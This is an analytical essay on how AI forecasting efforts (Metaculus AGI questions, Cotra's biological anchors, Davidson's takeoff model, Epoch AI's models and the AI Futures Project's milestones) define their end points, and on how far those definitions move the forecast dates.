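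The "unified" clause could still exclude a system that does everything on the list. Some companies connect a robot to a language model, which plans while a separate network controls the arms. Rivière and Denain mention that the robot maker Figure has linked its machines to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk expects xAI's Grok to direct Tesla's Optimus robots. Such a combination looks like the set of specialised parts that the clause forbids. Other developers extend a single language and vision model so that it also outputs movements, which fits the clause better. But they then fine-tune the model on particular physical tasks, and would have to show that it could still program and hold a conversation.

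### Whether assembly sets the date

In February 2025, Ånestrand wrote that AI seemed furthest from meeting the robotics and APPS criteria, and that robotics was probably the limiting one unless APPS had too many errors. If so, the strong question's date is mainly a forecast about robotics. Metaculus forecasts for separate events can help check this.

| Event | Forecast issued | Median | Forecasters |
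|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves over 80% of competition-level coding problems at the first try | February 2025 | 18 March 2027 | 138 |
| Barnett's long, informed, adversarial Turing test | February 2025 | 4 December 2028 | 171 |
| All four criteria | February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 1,499 |
| AI matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | October 2025 | 30 March 2027 | 219 |
| Barnett's Turing test | October 2025 | 10 May 2029 | 175 |
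| A reliable, general household robot | October 2025 | August 2032 | 53 |
| All four criteria | October 2025 | June 2033 | about 1,800 |
| Commercially available robots build a PC on their own | June 2026 | 13 August 2030 | 19 |
| All four criteria | October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | about 1,900 |

The coding forecast comes from the Metaculus question *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level*. In the same month, forecasters on another question expected AI to show competency on MMLU by August 2025. Neither benchmark could be the reason for a forecast date in the 2030s.

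The remaining criteria are the Turing test and the car assembly, and the October 2025 forecasts allow a rough comparison of the two. Barnett's question had an upper quartile of October 2033, so its forecasters gave a Turing pass about a 74% chance by June 2033, when the full list reached 50%. This comparison assumes that the two benchmarks were certain to be met by then. If the remaining two criteria are independent, the chance of meeting the assembly criterion is 0.50 ÷ 0.74, or about 68%. If AI passes the Turing test in every future in which a robot builds the car, the chance is 50%. In both cases, assembly is less likely than a Turing pass. The Turing test still contributes to the delay in the independent case, because removing it would raise the probability for the whole list from 50% to 68%.

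Between February and October 2025, the median for the full list moved 38 months later, while the median for Barnett's test moved only five. Neither benchmark became harder, so forecasters may have become more pessimistic about robots. But only four more people had forecast on Barnett's question by October, compared with about 300 more on the full list, so the median for Barnett's test may have been out of date.

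The robot forecasts are mixed. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a general household robot almost as late as the full list, but LEGO building at a kindergartner's level six years earlier. LEGO bricks are uniform and snap together, so the model car should fall in between. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is a closer match, since a PC also has small parts of different shapes. Users cite the need for millimetre-scale precision with several components at once as a reason for delay, and standardised components as a reason for speed. The question's median is three months before that of the full list. It requires robots that are on sale, whereas one laboratory demonstration would satisfy the Ferrari criterion. The question has only 19 forecasters, so it is a weak guide.

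It is therefore reasonable to expect the assembly criterion to be met last, and the Turing test to be passed only a little earlier. But assembly also depends on intelligence. Rivière and Denain describe furniture assembly as a problem of multi-step planning as well as of tools and two-handed coordination, and they expect general language and vision models to take over more of the planning. Users of the PC question cite new robot models that Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind released in April 2026 as reasons for an earlier date. Although progress in the underlying AI wouldn't improve a robot's hands, it would still help a robot meet the criterion sooner.

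### Changes to the wording and the date range

The question opened on 23 August 2020, but its criteria refer to a "circa-2021" model car and to a question set that came out in September 2020, so someone must have revised the wording after forecasting began. A later revision, made between February 2025 and March 2026, removed the 75% minimum. This could only make the criteria easier to meet, so a forecaster who noticed it had a reason to choose an earlier date. The effect was probably small, because few people thought MMLU was delaying the question's resolution.

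The range of permitted dates on Metaculus also changed. In August 2025 it ran to December 2199, but by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, it ended in 2079.

Whether this could move the median depends on how Metaculus handled the probability after the new limit. If it moved that probability into a single category for all later dates, the median stayed the same, because that probability was already later than the median. Metaculus probably did this, since the site lets users put probability beyond the end of a range.

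If Metaculus instead discarded that probability and scaled the rest back up to 100%, the median moved earlier. If the discarded share was 8%, for example, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 46%, half of the remaining 92%. The August 2025 forecast rose from 25% by November 2027 to 50% by July 2032, or about 5.4 points a year, and then by about 2.7 points a year until December 2041. At those rates, a four-point shift would bring the median forward by between nine and eighteen months.

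The published medians don't show which of these happened. The median fell by nine months, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. But it had risen by 27 months between February and August 2025, from April 2030 to July 2032, even though the range was the same in both months.

The new range cannot explain most of the later shift, because the median moved another 22 months earlier, to November 2030, between March and October 2026, after the range had already changed. Rescaling could account for the whole move since October 2025 only if it had discarded roughly a quarter of all the probability. The October 2025 forecast put only a quarter on dates after June 2045, so nearly all of that quarter would have had to fall after 2079.

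## How biological anchors defines transformative AI, and what it calculates

The Metaculus lists test what an AI system can do, whereas Cotra defines transformative AI by its economic effect. To get a date, she had to convert that effect into an amount of training compute, and the resulting calculation doesn't use the size of the effect.

### From the Industrial Revolution to tenfold growth

Open Philanthropy began using the term "transformative AI" while deciding how much to prioritise risks from AI. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, compared transformative AI with both the Industrial Revolution and the agricultural revolution in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He chose them because he thought they had changed civilisation more than any other events, and he was looking for causes that could affect the most people most deeply.

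According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), terms such as AGI and "human-level AI" imply that human-like or very general systems deserve most of the concern. Karnofsky's term, "transformative AI", also covers narrower systems. One of his examples is AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. It would count if it sped up technology enough, even if it could do nothing else.

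Comparing a future event with the Industrial Revolution takes a lot of judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages worldwide, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
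- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

He admitted that this was still "far from precise", and that neither definition strictly implies the other. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how large a change it had in mind, because other people use "transformative" for much smaller changes.

Cotra replaced the historical comparison with a growth rate. *How Roodman’s GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes her definition of transformative AI as software that "causes a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable.

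The world economy grows by about 2–3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means growth of 20–30% a year, the range given in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. An economy growing at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^4 times its original size after four years. At 20%, this is 1.2^4, or 2.07. This is why Cotra added that if transformative AI is developed in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. The table also shows a threefold acceleration for comparison.

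| Yearly growth | Size after four years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (today, low) | 1.08 times | 35 years |
| 3% (today, high) | 1.13 times | 23 years |
| 6% (threefold, low) | 1.26 times | 12 years |
| 9% (threefold, high) | 1.41 times | 8 years |
| 20% (tenfold, low) | 2.07 times | 3.8 years |
| 30% (tenfold, high) | 2.86 times | 2.6 years |

Her definition is easier to apply than Karnofsky's, but it leaves out some changes that his might include. For example, a government could use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent without the economy growing any faster. That might satisfy Karnofsky's third description, but not the tenfold-growth definition.

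### Potential growth and actual growth

Cotra's definition depends on how much growth AI would produce if it were used wherever profitable, so slow adoption doesn't delay the date when AI counts as transformative. For example, software might be able to do most office work for less than people charge, but licensing rules, unions and cautious managers might keep it out of most offices. Growth might then rise only to 4% a year, but the software would still be transformative under Cotra's definition if using it wherever profitable would have raised growth to 20%.

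High running costs could delay it, though. If software did an accountant's work perfectly but cost $200 an hour to run, and an accountant charged $50, replacing the accountant would not be profitable. If the running cost later fell to $20, the same software would start to count.

Potential growth is also hard to observe. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as occurring in a year when GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which anyone could check against economic statistics. Comparing output with its previous peak avoids counting a rebound after a crash. But this threshold measures actual growth, so slow adoption of AI would delay reaching it.

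*How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* applies Cotra's definition to a projection of world output by the economist David Roodman. On the median path, output doubles between 2037 and 2040, so the post puts transformative AI at about 2037. This assumes that people adopt the software at once. If adoption took five years, the software that caused the doubling would have met Cotra's definition in about 2032. In this forecast, the date depends on the growth threshold, because growth is speeding up and a lower threshold would be reached earlier.

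### From economic growth to a brain-sized model

No known formula gives the compute needed for 30% growth. In a 2021 interview with the AXRP podcast, Cotra explained that she used a proxy, a single trained AI model that would cause the transition if people ran many copies of it everywhere. Her forecast estimates the compute required for this "transformative model".

The proxy is narrower than the definition. Several specialised programs could together speed up growth tenfold, and they would count as transformative AI even though Anthony's "unified" clause would exclude them from the weak AGI question. Cotra gave this as a reason transformative AI might arrive before her model's date.

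To connect growth with the brain, Cotra imagined a "virtual human", or virtual professional, that could do the range of jobs a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. It would not need to do physical work, since remote workers act only through a computer. She believed that such a worker would be transformative if somebody trained it today, because people could run as many copies as they had computers for. Economists disagree about whether growth would rise that much.

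Cotra didn't expect developers to build exactly this virtual professional. A transformative model might be much better than people at some tasks and unable to do others. She treated the virtual professional as sufficient for transformation and not much more capable than necessary. If that is right, a modeller can estimate the compute for a transformative model by starting from the human brain and adjusting.

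### The training equation

For the hypotheses to which she gave most weight, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the training requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that amount of data would be three or four words, which is what a person typically reads in a second. H is the effective horizon, in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. K × P^α is the number of rounds of feedback the model needs. Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from how much data earlier AI models of different sizes had needed.

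Cotra's estimate of F starts from the human brain, which has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second. If each firing counts as 1 to 10 FLOP, the brain performs around 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. This gives an F of about 10^16.

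Cotra set P at about a thirtieth of F, or 3 × 10^14 parameters, because the two are roughly proportional in existing neural networks. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reduces the equation to H × 10^30 FLOP. Since F is 10^16, the model needs around 10^14 rounds of feedback, and the total compute depends on H, the length of each round.

### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change to it has made it better or worse. In Cotra's examples, a language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while a program playing the strategy game StarCraft might get feedback after ten minutes, when it wins or loses. A student might work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which takes years.

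A long task doesn't always have a long horizon. A customer service call lasts several minutes, but Cotra expected a model to learn most of what it needs over much shorter stretches. She reasoned that much of the work is producing sensible English, and that the right reply usually depends on what the caller has just said. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that has practised writing the next sentence a million times could write a whole essay by repeating that step, without having attempted a million complete essays. Trainers can also reward progress before a task is finished.

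Other abilities might not break down like this. Cotra thought a transformative model might have to reproduce abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, in which case each round of feedback could also take years. She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

She divided the range into three hypotheses. The table shows these alongside her other hypotheses, with medians and weights from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The lifetime and evolution anchors set the ends of her compute range. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

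| Hypothesis | Effective horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of the above are far too low | – | Higher | 10% |

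The formula H × 10^30 roughly reproduces the three horizon medians. The logarithmic midpoints of the short, medium and long ranges are about 30 seconds, nine hours and a year, which give 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Cotra puts the top of the range at about 10^38, slightly above Epoch AI's figure for the long horizon. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still in flux.

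The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, affordable compute doubles 1.3 times a year (1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) and grows tenfold in about 2.6 years. At that rate, the five tenfold increases between the medians would take about 13 years.

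Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Once spending reaches the cap and almost stops growing, each tenfold increase in compute takes about 4.2 years, and closing the same gap takes 21 years. Hardware eventually stops improving in her model, which would widen the gap, but she allowed algorithms to improve more for the long horizon than for the medium one, which would narrow it. A disagreement about how AI learns can therefore move the date by one or two decades, even when both sides use the same definition of transformative AI.

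### Changing "tenfold" to "threefold"

This calculation does not use the growth threshold. F comes from estimates of the brain's computation, P is derived from F, and K and α come from research on how machine learning scales. H depends on a judgment about learning. The affordability side depends on hardware prices, algorithms and spending. The cap on spending depends on economic growth, but only on the economy's ordinary growth before transformative AI arrives.

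If Cotra had written "threefold" in her definition and changed nothing else, the model's median would still be 2052. A footnote in *Grokking Bioanchors* makes a similar point, saying that she would probably have used the same anchors with somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. Karnofsky also describes the model's question without any growth threshold, as when it will be affordable to train an AI model on the hardest tasks that people can do.

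The calculation also leaves out the condition about profitable use, though including it would probably make little difference. A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second uses 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP in an hour. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the invented 2020 price from the toy example, an hour's work would cost $360. If that price halved every 2.5 years, an hour would cost about $23 in 2030 and $1.40 in 2040. By the time a developer could afford to train such a model, running it would probably be cheaper than hiring a person.

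A lower threshold could still affect the date by changing the modeller's judgments about what the AI must be able to do, including how large the model must be. Cotra divided the size by ten because a transformative model needn't match a person at everything. Somebody aiming for only threefold growth might divide it by a hundred, which would make F ten times smaller and bring the date forward by 2.6 to 4.2 years at the rates above. The effect would be somewhat larger in practice, because a smaller model also needs fewer rounds of feedback.

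The modeller might also change the weights on the horizons. Cotra thought short-horizon models could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do. Her examples include customer service, routine programming, booking appointments and tracking down citations. The less growth the definition requires, the more plausible it is that automating or speeding up this kind of work would meet it.

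A rough calculation that treats each hypothesis in the table as a single value, its median, shows how much this could matter. Adding up the weights from the top gives 30% by 10^33 FLOP and 60% by 3 × 10^34, so the overall median is 3 × 10^34. Moving all 20 points from the long horizon to the short one brings the total to 50% at 10^33. The median requirement is then 30 times smaller, and the median date moves about four to six years earlier. Even this large change in the weights has less effect than switching from the long-horizon hypothesis alone to the short-horizon one alone, because the other hypotheses still count toward the median.

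Cotra told AXRP that weighting all the anchors equally, or using only the three horizon hypotheses with equal weights, gave a median close to her own. The probabilities for the next five or ten years changed much more.

Cotra reduced the probability of very low compute requirements because, if $1 million were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would probably have done it already. The same argument works for a threshold of threefold growth, since AI had not produced that by 2020 either.

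The definition thus affects the date indirectly, by an amount that depends on how much the modeller's judgments change. If both judgments changed as in these examples, the median would move by roughly six to ten years. Cotra lowered her bar for transformative AI in 2022, when she also updated other parts of her forecast.

Treating 2052 as a forecast of 20–30% growth also requires assuming, from outside the model, that a system trained with this much compute could cause that growth. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest on risks to humanity, seem to have doubted this or some other part of the method. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their estimates of hardware prices, spending and similar quantities into Cotra's model. The resulting dates for transformative AI were earlier than those the forecasters gave when they considered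 everything.

### Is "transformative AI" too vague to forecast?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding has argued that the definitions of transformative AI are too vague to say in which year it will be developed. The Industrial Revolution is often dated from 1760 to 1840, and the world economy almost tripled in that time. Between 1940 and 2020, the economy grew about thirtyfold, with software playing a major part. Vinding suggested that existing software could therefore already be said to have had at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

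The tenfold-growth definition avoids this particular objection. Thirtyfold growth over 80 years averages 4.3% a year, far below 20%. By Vinding's figures, growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged about 1.4% a year, which is slower than the world economy grows today. The Industrial Revolution was exceptional because growth accelerated compared with earlier centuries, and Cotra's definition is also based on acceleration.

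Vinding also objected to the growth definition, for two reasons. If growth increased tenfold, software might be only one of several necessary causes, and the definition gives no rule for when to attribute the increase to it. His more serious objection was that the definition excludes many of the futures that people worry about. For example, AI could gradually and permanently change which values guide society while the economy grew by only 1% a year for 150 years.

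Karnofsky conceded that the term "transformative AI" was quite vague and that he wouldn't simply hand it to professional forecasters. But he said it pointed to something important that he hadn't seen anyone describe better. He also noted that a footnote in Cotra's report allows for AI that transforms the world without GDP changing as the definition describes. Vinding was not satisfied, and asked why a concept unsuitable for forecasters would be suitable for forecasting a single year.

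The footnote helps with the slow-growth futures, but it gives up some of the precision that made the growth definition attractive. A better reply is that an approximate description of the event was enough for Open Philanthropy's purposes, especially when the compute requirement is itself so uncertain. Cotra told AXRP that the most important question for the organization's decisions was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years.

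The model's calculation is also more precise than the definition. In 2052, an observer could check whether a developer can afford a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms. That would not show whether the resulting system was transformative, so Vinding's objection still applies to 2052 as the date of transformative AI, though it is much weaker against 2052 as the date when training on that scale becomes affordable.

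## How later compute models define their end point

The models that followed had the same problem as Cotra's biological anchors, because no formula converts an economic upheaval into an amount of compute. Most of them instead estimate when AI will have a particular ability, such as doing all the work of researchers, and several leave economic growth out of the calculation. Some estimate dates for more than one event in the same run, so a reader can see how many years the date moves when only the definition changes.

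### PASTA, or automated science

In 2021 Karnofsky narrowed his idea of transformative AI to a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or several working together. It resembles the first of his three descriptions from 2016, AI that does the work of scientists unaided.

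Karnofsky chose research because progress in it could speed up further progress. People can copy software, so AI that does research would multiply the number of researchers. Some of them would work on improving computers and AI, which would allow still more researchers. He expected explosive economic growth to follow from PASTA, but growth isn't part of the definition. If an AI system could do all research but governments banned its use, PASTA would exist even if the economy grew no faster than before.

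Karnofsky drew on Cotra's compute model, surveys of AI researchers and arguments from economic history instead of building a new compute model for PASTA. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. PASTA therefore serves the same purpose as Cotra's virtual professional, which is to describe what a brain-sized model should be able to do. Like the growth threshold, it affects the compute estimate only through the modeller's other judgments.

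### Cotra's lower bar in 2022

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

In 2020 Cotra pictured transformative AI as a virtual professional, especially one that could do scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI would only need to automate most machine learning research and engineering, if this made AI progress many times faster. She expected the better AI that resulted to soon automate the rest of science.

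Cotra listed her reasons for an earlier date roughly in order of importance, but didn't say how many years each was worth.

| Reason for an earlier date | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Lower bar |
| The first transformative models needn't learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Follows mainly from the lower bar |
| Scaling up language models to roughly brain size might be enough | An older idea that the lower bar made more plausible |
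| Profits and AI itself would speed up investment and research | Better modelling |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New evidence |
| AI did better on some benchmarks than forecasters had expected | New evidence |
| A dollar already bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed | Corrected input |

The top three reasons all depend to some extent on the lower bar. The new evidence mattered less. Cotra had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the techniques of 2020 would eventually work, so two more years of success made her only modestly more confident.

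Two of the reasons can be roughly quantified. At the rates in Cotra's 2020 model, a tenfold increase in affordable compute takes 2.6 to 4.2 years, so the corrected hardware price accounts for about 2.5 to 4 years. She said that the lower bar reduced both the size of the model and its effective horizon. In the example of threefold growth, changing those two judgments moved the median by 6 to 10 years. The total is 8.5 to 14 years, so the lower bar and the price correction could explain most or all of the ten-year move. This is only a plausibility check, because the changes in that example were invented, but Cotra's own ordering of the reasons supports the same conclusion.

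The lower bar is only partly a change of definition. Cotra was still forecasting a transformation of the world, but had changed her mind about which ability would be enough to cause it. In her example, the field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, but would need only one if it suddenly had AI systems that could do AI development ten times faster. On this view, AI that can do the work of scientists arrives soon after AI that can do the work of AI developers, and earlier than she had thought.

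One reader of Cotra's update objected that computing power limits AI research more than researchers' time does. Some of the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of compute, and automated researchers would still have to wait for the computers. If the objection is right, AI research might be automated many years before science is, and Cotra's 2040 date would apply to a much smaller event than her 2052 date.

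The same finding can move two forecasts in opposite directions, depending on how each defines its end point. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that a language model of a given size should train on more data than developers had thought. Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so more data meant more compute and pointed towards a later date. If a forecaster fixes a level of performance instead, the finding means that level takes less compute to reach, which brings the date forward.

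### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

In Cotra's 2020 model, AI progress depends on what people spend on it, and AI itself has no effect on it. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds AI's effect on its own progress. His starting point is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and his end point is AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so a task that made up 2% of the value of all cognitive work counts as 2%, however many people did it.

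*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's shorter post on the report, calls the end point AGI, meaning AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. This AI can be one system or many. The economy matters to this definition only in how the tasks are weighted, so AI could be capable of 100% of the tasks before anyone had used it for most of them.

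The modeller enters the thresholds as amounts of effective compute, choosing how much would be needed to train AI that can do 100% of tasks, using the same kind of estimate as biological anchors, and how much less would be enough for 20%. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in hardware and software research. This speeds up the research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

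Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's estimate that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. With the settings Davidson chose, the model put AGI in 2040, which would place the 20% threshold in about 2037.

The feedback makes the effect of the definition much smaller than in Cotra's model. Suppose 100% automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. That is four tenfold increases, which would take over ten years at 2.6 years each. For them to fit into three years, effective compute has to grow tenfold every nine months.

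Newer data changed Davidson's forecast date much more than his choice of threshold did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. With updated figures, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s for the same definition of AGI.

### Scientific papers that a judge can't identify

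Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first released in May 2023, defines transformative AI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution if widely deployed. Its calculation uses a narrower end point and estimates the compute needed to train a model whose scientific writing a judge couldn't reliably tell from an expert's. Epoch AI considered writing at this level a strong candidate for a task that would be transformative once AI mastered it.

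The method starts with a language model's average error, or loss, in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Earlier research found that the loss follows

L = E + A × N^−0.34 + B × D^−0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because human writing is never fully predictable. The excess, L − E, measures how far the model's writing still differs from human writing. The smaller the excess, the more text a judge has to read before the difference shows.

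The threshold is the number of tokens a human judge needs, which Epoch AI calls "k-performance". Epoch AI staff gave this threshold an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The staff also guessed that people need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, and called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

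Raising the threshold greatly increases the compute required. If a developer balances model size and data well, the excess is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, which is (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28). If the judge needs ten times as much text, the excess must be ten times smaller, which takes 10^6.5 (about three million) times as much compute. Epoch AI regarded the method as giving an upper limit, so it multiplied the distance of each requirement from 10^25 FLOP by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale. After this adjustment, a judge who needs ten times as much text adds about 4.7 tenfold increases in compute instead of 6.5.

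Under the model's default trends, effective compute grows by about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, requiring ten times as much text delays the date by about six years, and by more once spending nears its limit. Staff who agreed on every trend could still differ by a decade because one set the threshold at 2,000 tokens and another at 222,000.

The original default settings of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The latest version gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Between the two versions, Epoch AI revised its estimates of spending and algorithmic progress, fixed an error, and began to treat the compute requirement explicitly as an upper limit. It kept the same definition of transformative AI. Epoch AI presents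 the result as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view.

With input estimates from superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With estimates from the tournament's experts, it gives 65%. When asked directly in a later survey, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. They may have doubted the compute requirement, or doubted that AI able to write convincing papers would transform the economy, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

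Epoch AI's threshold amounts to a Turing test whose length is measured in tokens. In a two-hour conversation, an AI system that typed for half the time at 40 words a minute would produce about 3,200 tokens, far fewer than the 21,000 in the middle of Epoch AI's range. But the judges in the strong AGI question can choose questions to expose the machine, while Epoch AI's formula only covers a judge who reads the model's text without steering it.

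### GATE and growth as an output

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model calculates economic growth as one of its results. Like Davidson's model, it starts from an estimate of the effective compute needed to automate all tasks and lets automation speed up AI research. Both models also simulate economic output, which in GATE depends on automation and investment.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. That date marks when AI reaches a level of ability, but a user could also look up the year in which economic growth passes any chosen level. Suppose, as an invented example, that growth in one run first reaches 9% in 2034 and 30% in 2036. These rates are three and ten times today's 3%, so changing the threshold from "tenfold" to "threefold" would make the date two years earlier. The same change had no direct effect on Cotra's calculation.

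Cotra's definition concerns potential growth, while GATE calculates actual growth in a simulated economy, which also depends on how fast people invest. The year of 30% growth in GATE therefore still isn't exactly the date in Cotra's definition.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, predicts when AI will gain each of a series of abilities. None of the definitions of these abilities requires economic growth or a set of exam results.

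| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI research, with judgment about experiments that matches the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher |
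| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model first estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. It then simulates how quickly AI that codes for itself would improve at choosing and interpreting experiments. The group describes its conversion from research ability to the general abilities of TED-AI and ASI as very rough.

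The original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A forecaster extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder would have.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo lowered that horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because a new model had impressed him. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months. His median for an Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the lower threshold accounts for perhaps a third of the move. Faster growth and newly tested models account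 for the rest. Like Cotra in 2022, he revised his view of what it would take to cause the event and kept his definition of the event.

The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

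The table keeps his other estimates fixed and changes only the uplift that counts as an Automated Coder. The full AI Futures model has a median of 32 for this uplift, and the 10 and 100 are for comparison.

| Uplift required | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

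A tenfold change in the threshold moves the date by only 17 months. Other inputs matter as much or more. An uplift of 20 arrives in early 2030 if the doubling time is ten months, or if current uplift is only 1.04. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR thought its estimates were too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

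The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which the forecasters expect to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, raising the required revenue tenfold would delay the date by 1.2 to 1.4 years. The model thus includes an economic measure again, but only as a sign that AI can replace a company's programmers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had chosen the inputs, because the same few people guessed them for all three methods. They tried to make their guesses before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

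Differences between the forecasters are as large as most of these changes in threshold. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the April update, which left it two years later than Kokotajlo's. Both men use the same equations and the same definition, so the difference comes from the forecaster. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo. The website had been showing results with Lifland's settings.

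In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years, so his median gap was between one and three years. With his settings, the model's estimate for three years was 43%, so its median gap was longer than three years. Lifland shortened the gap because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy.

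Kokotajlo appears to expect a shorter gap between Automated Coder and TED-AI, which covers virtually all cognitive work. A reader commenting on the August update noted that Kokotajlo's TED-AI median was less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029. If his Automated Coder median was still close to mid-2028, the two medians were less than a year apart.

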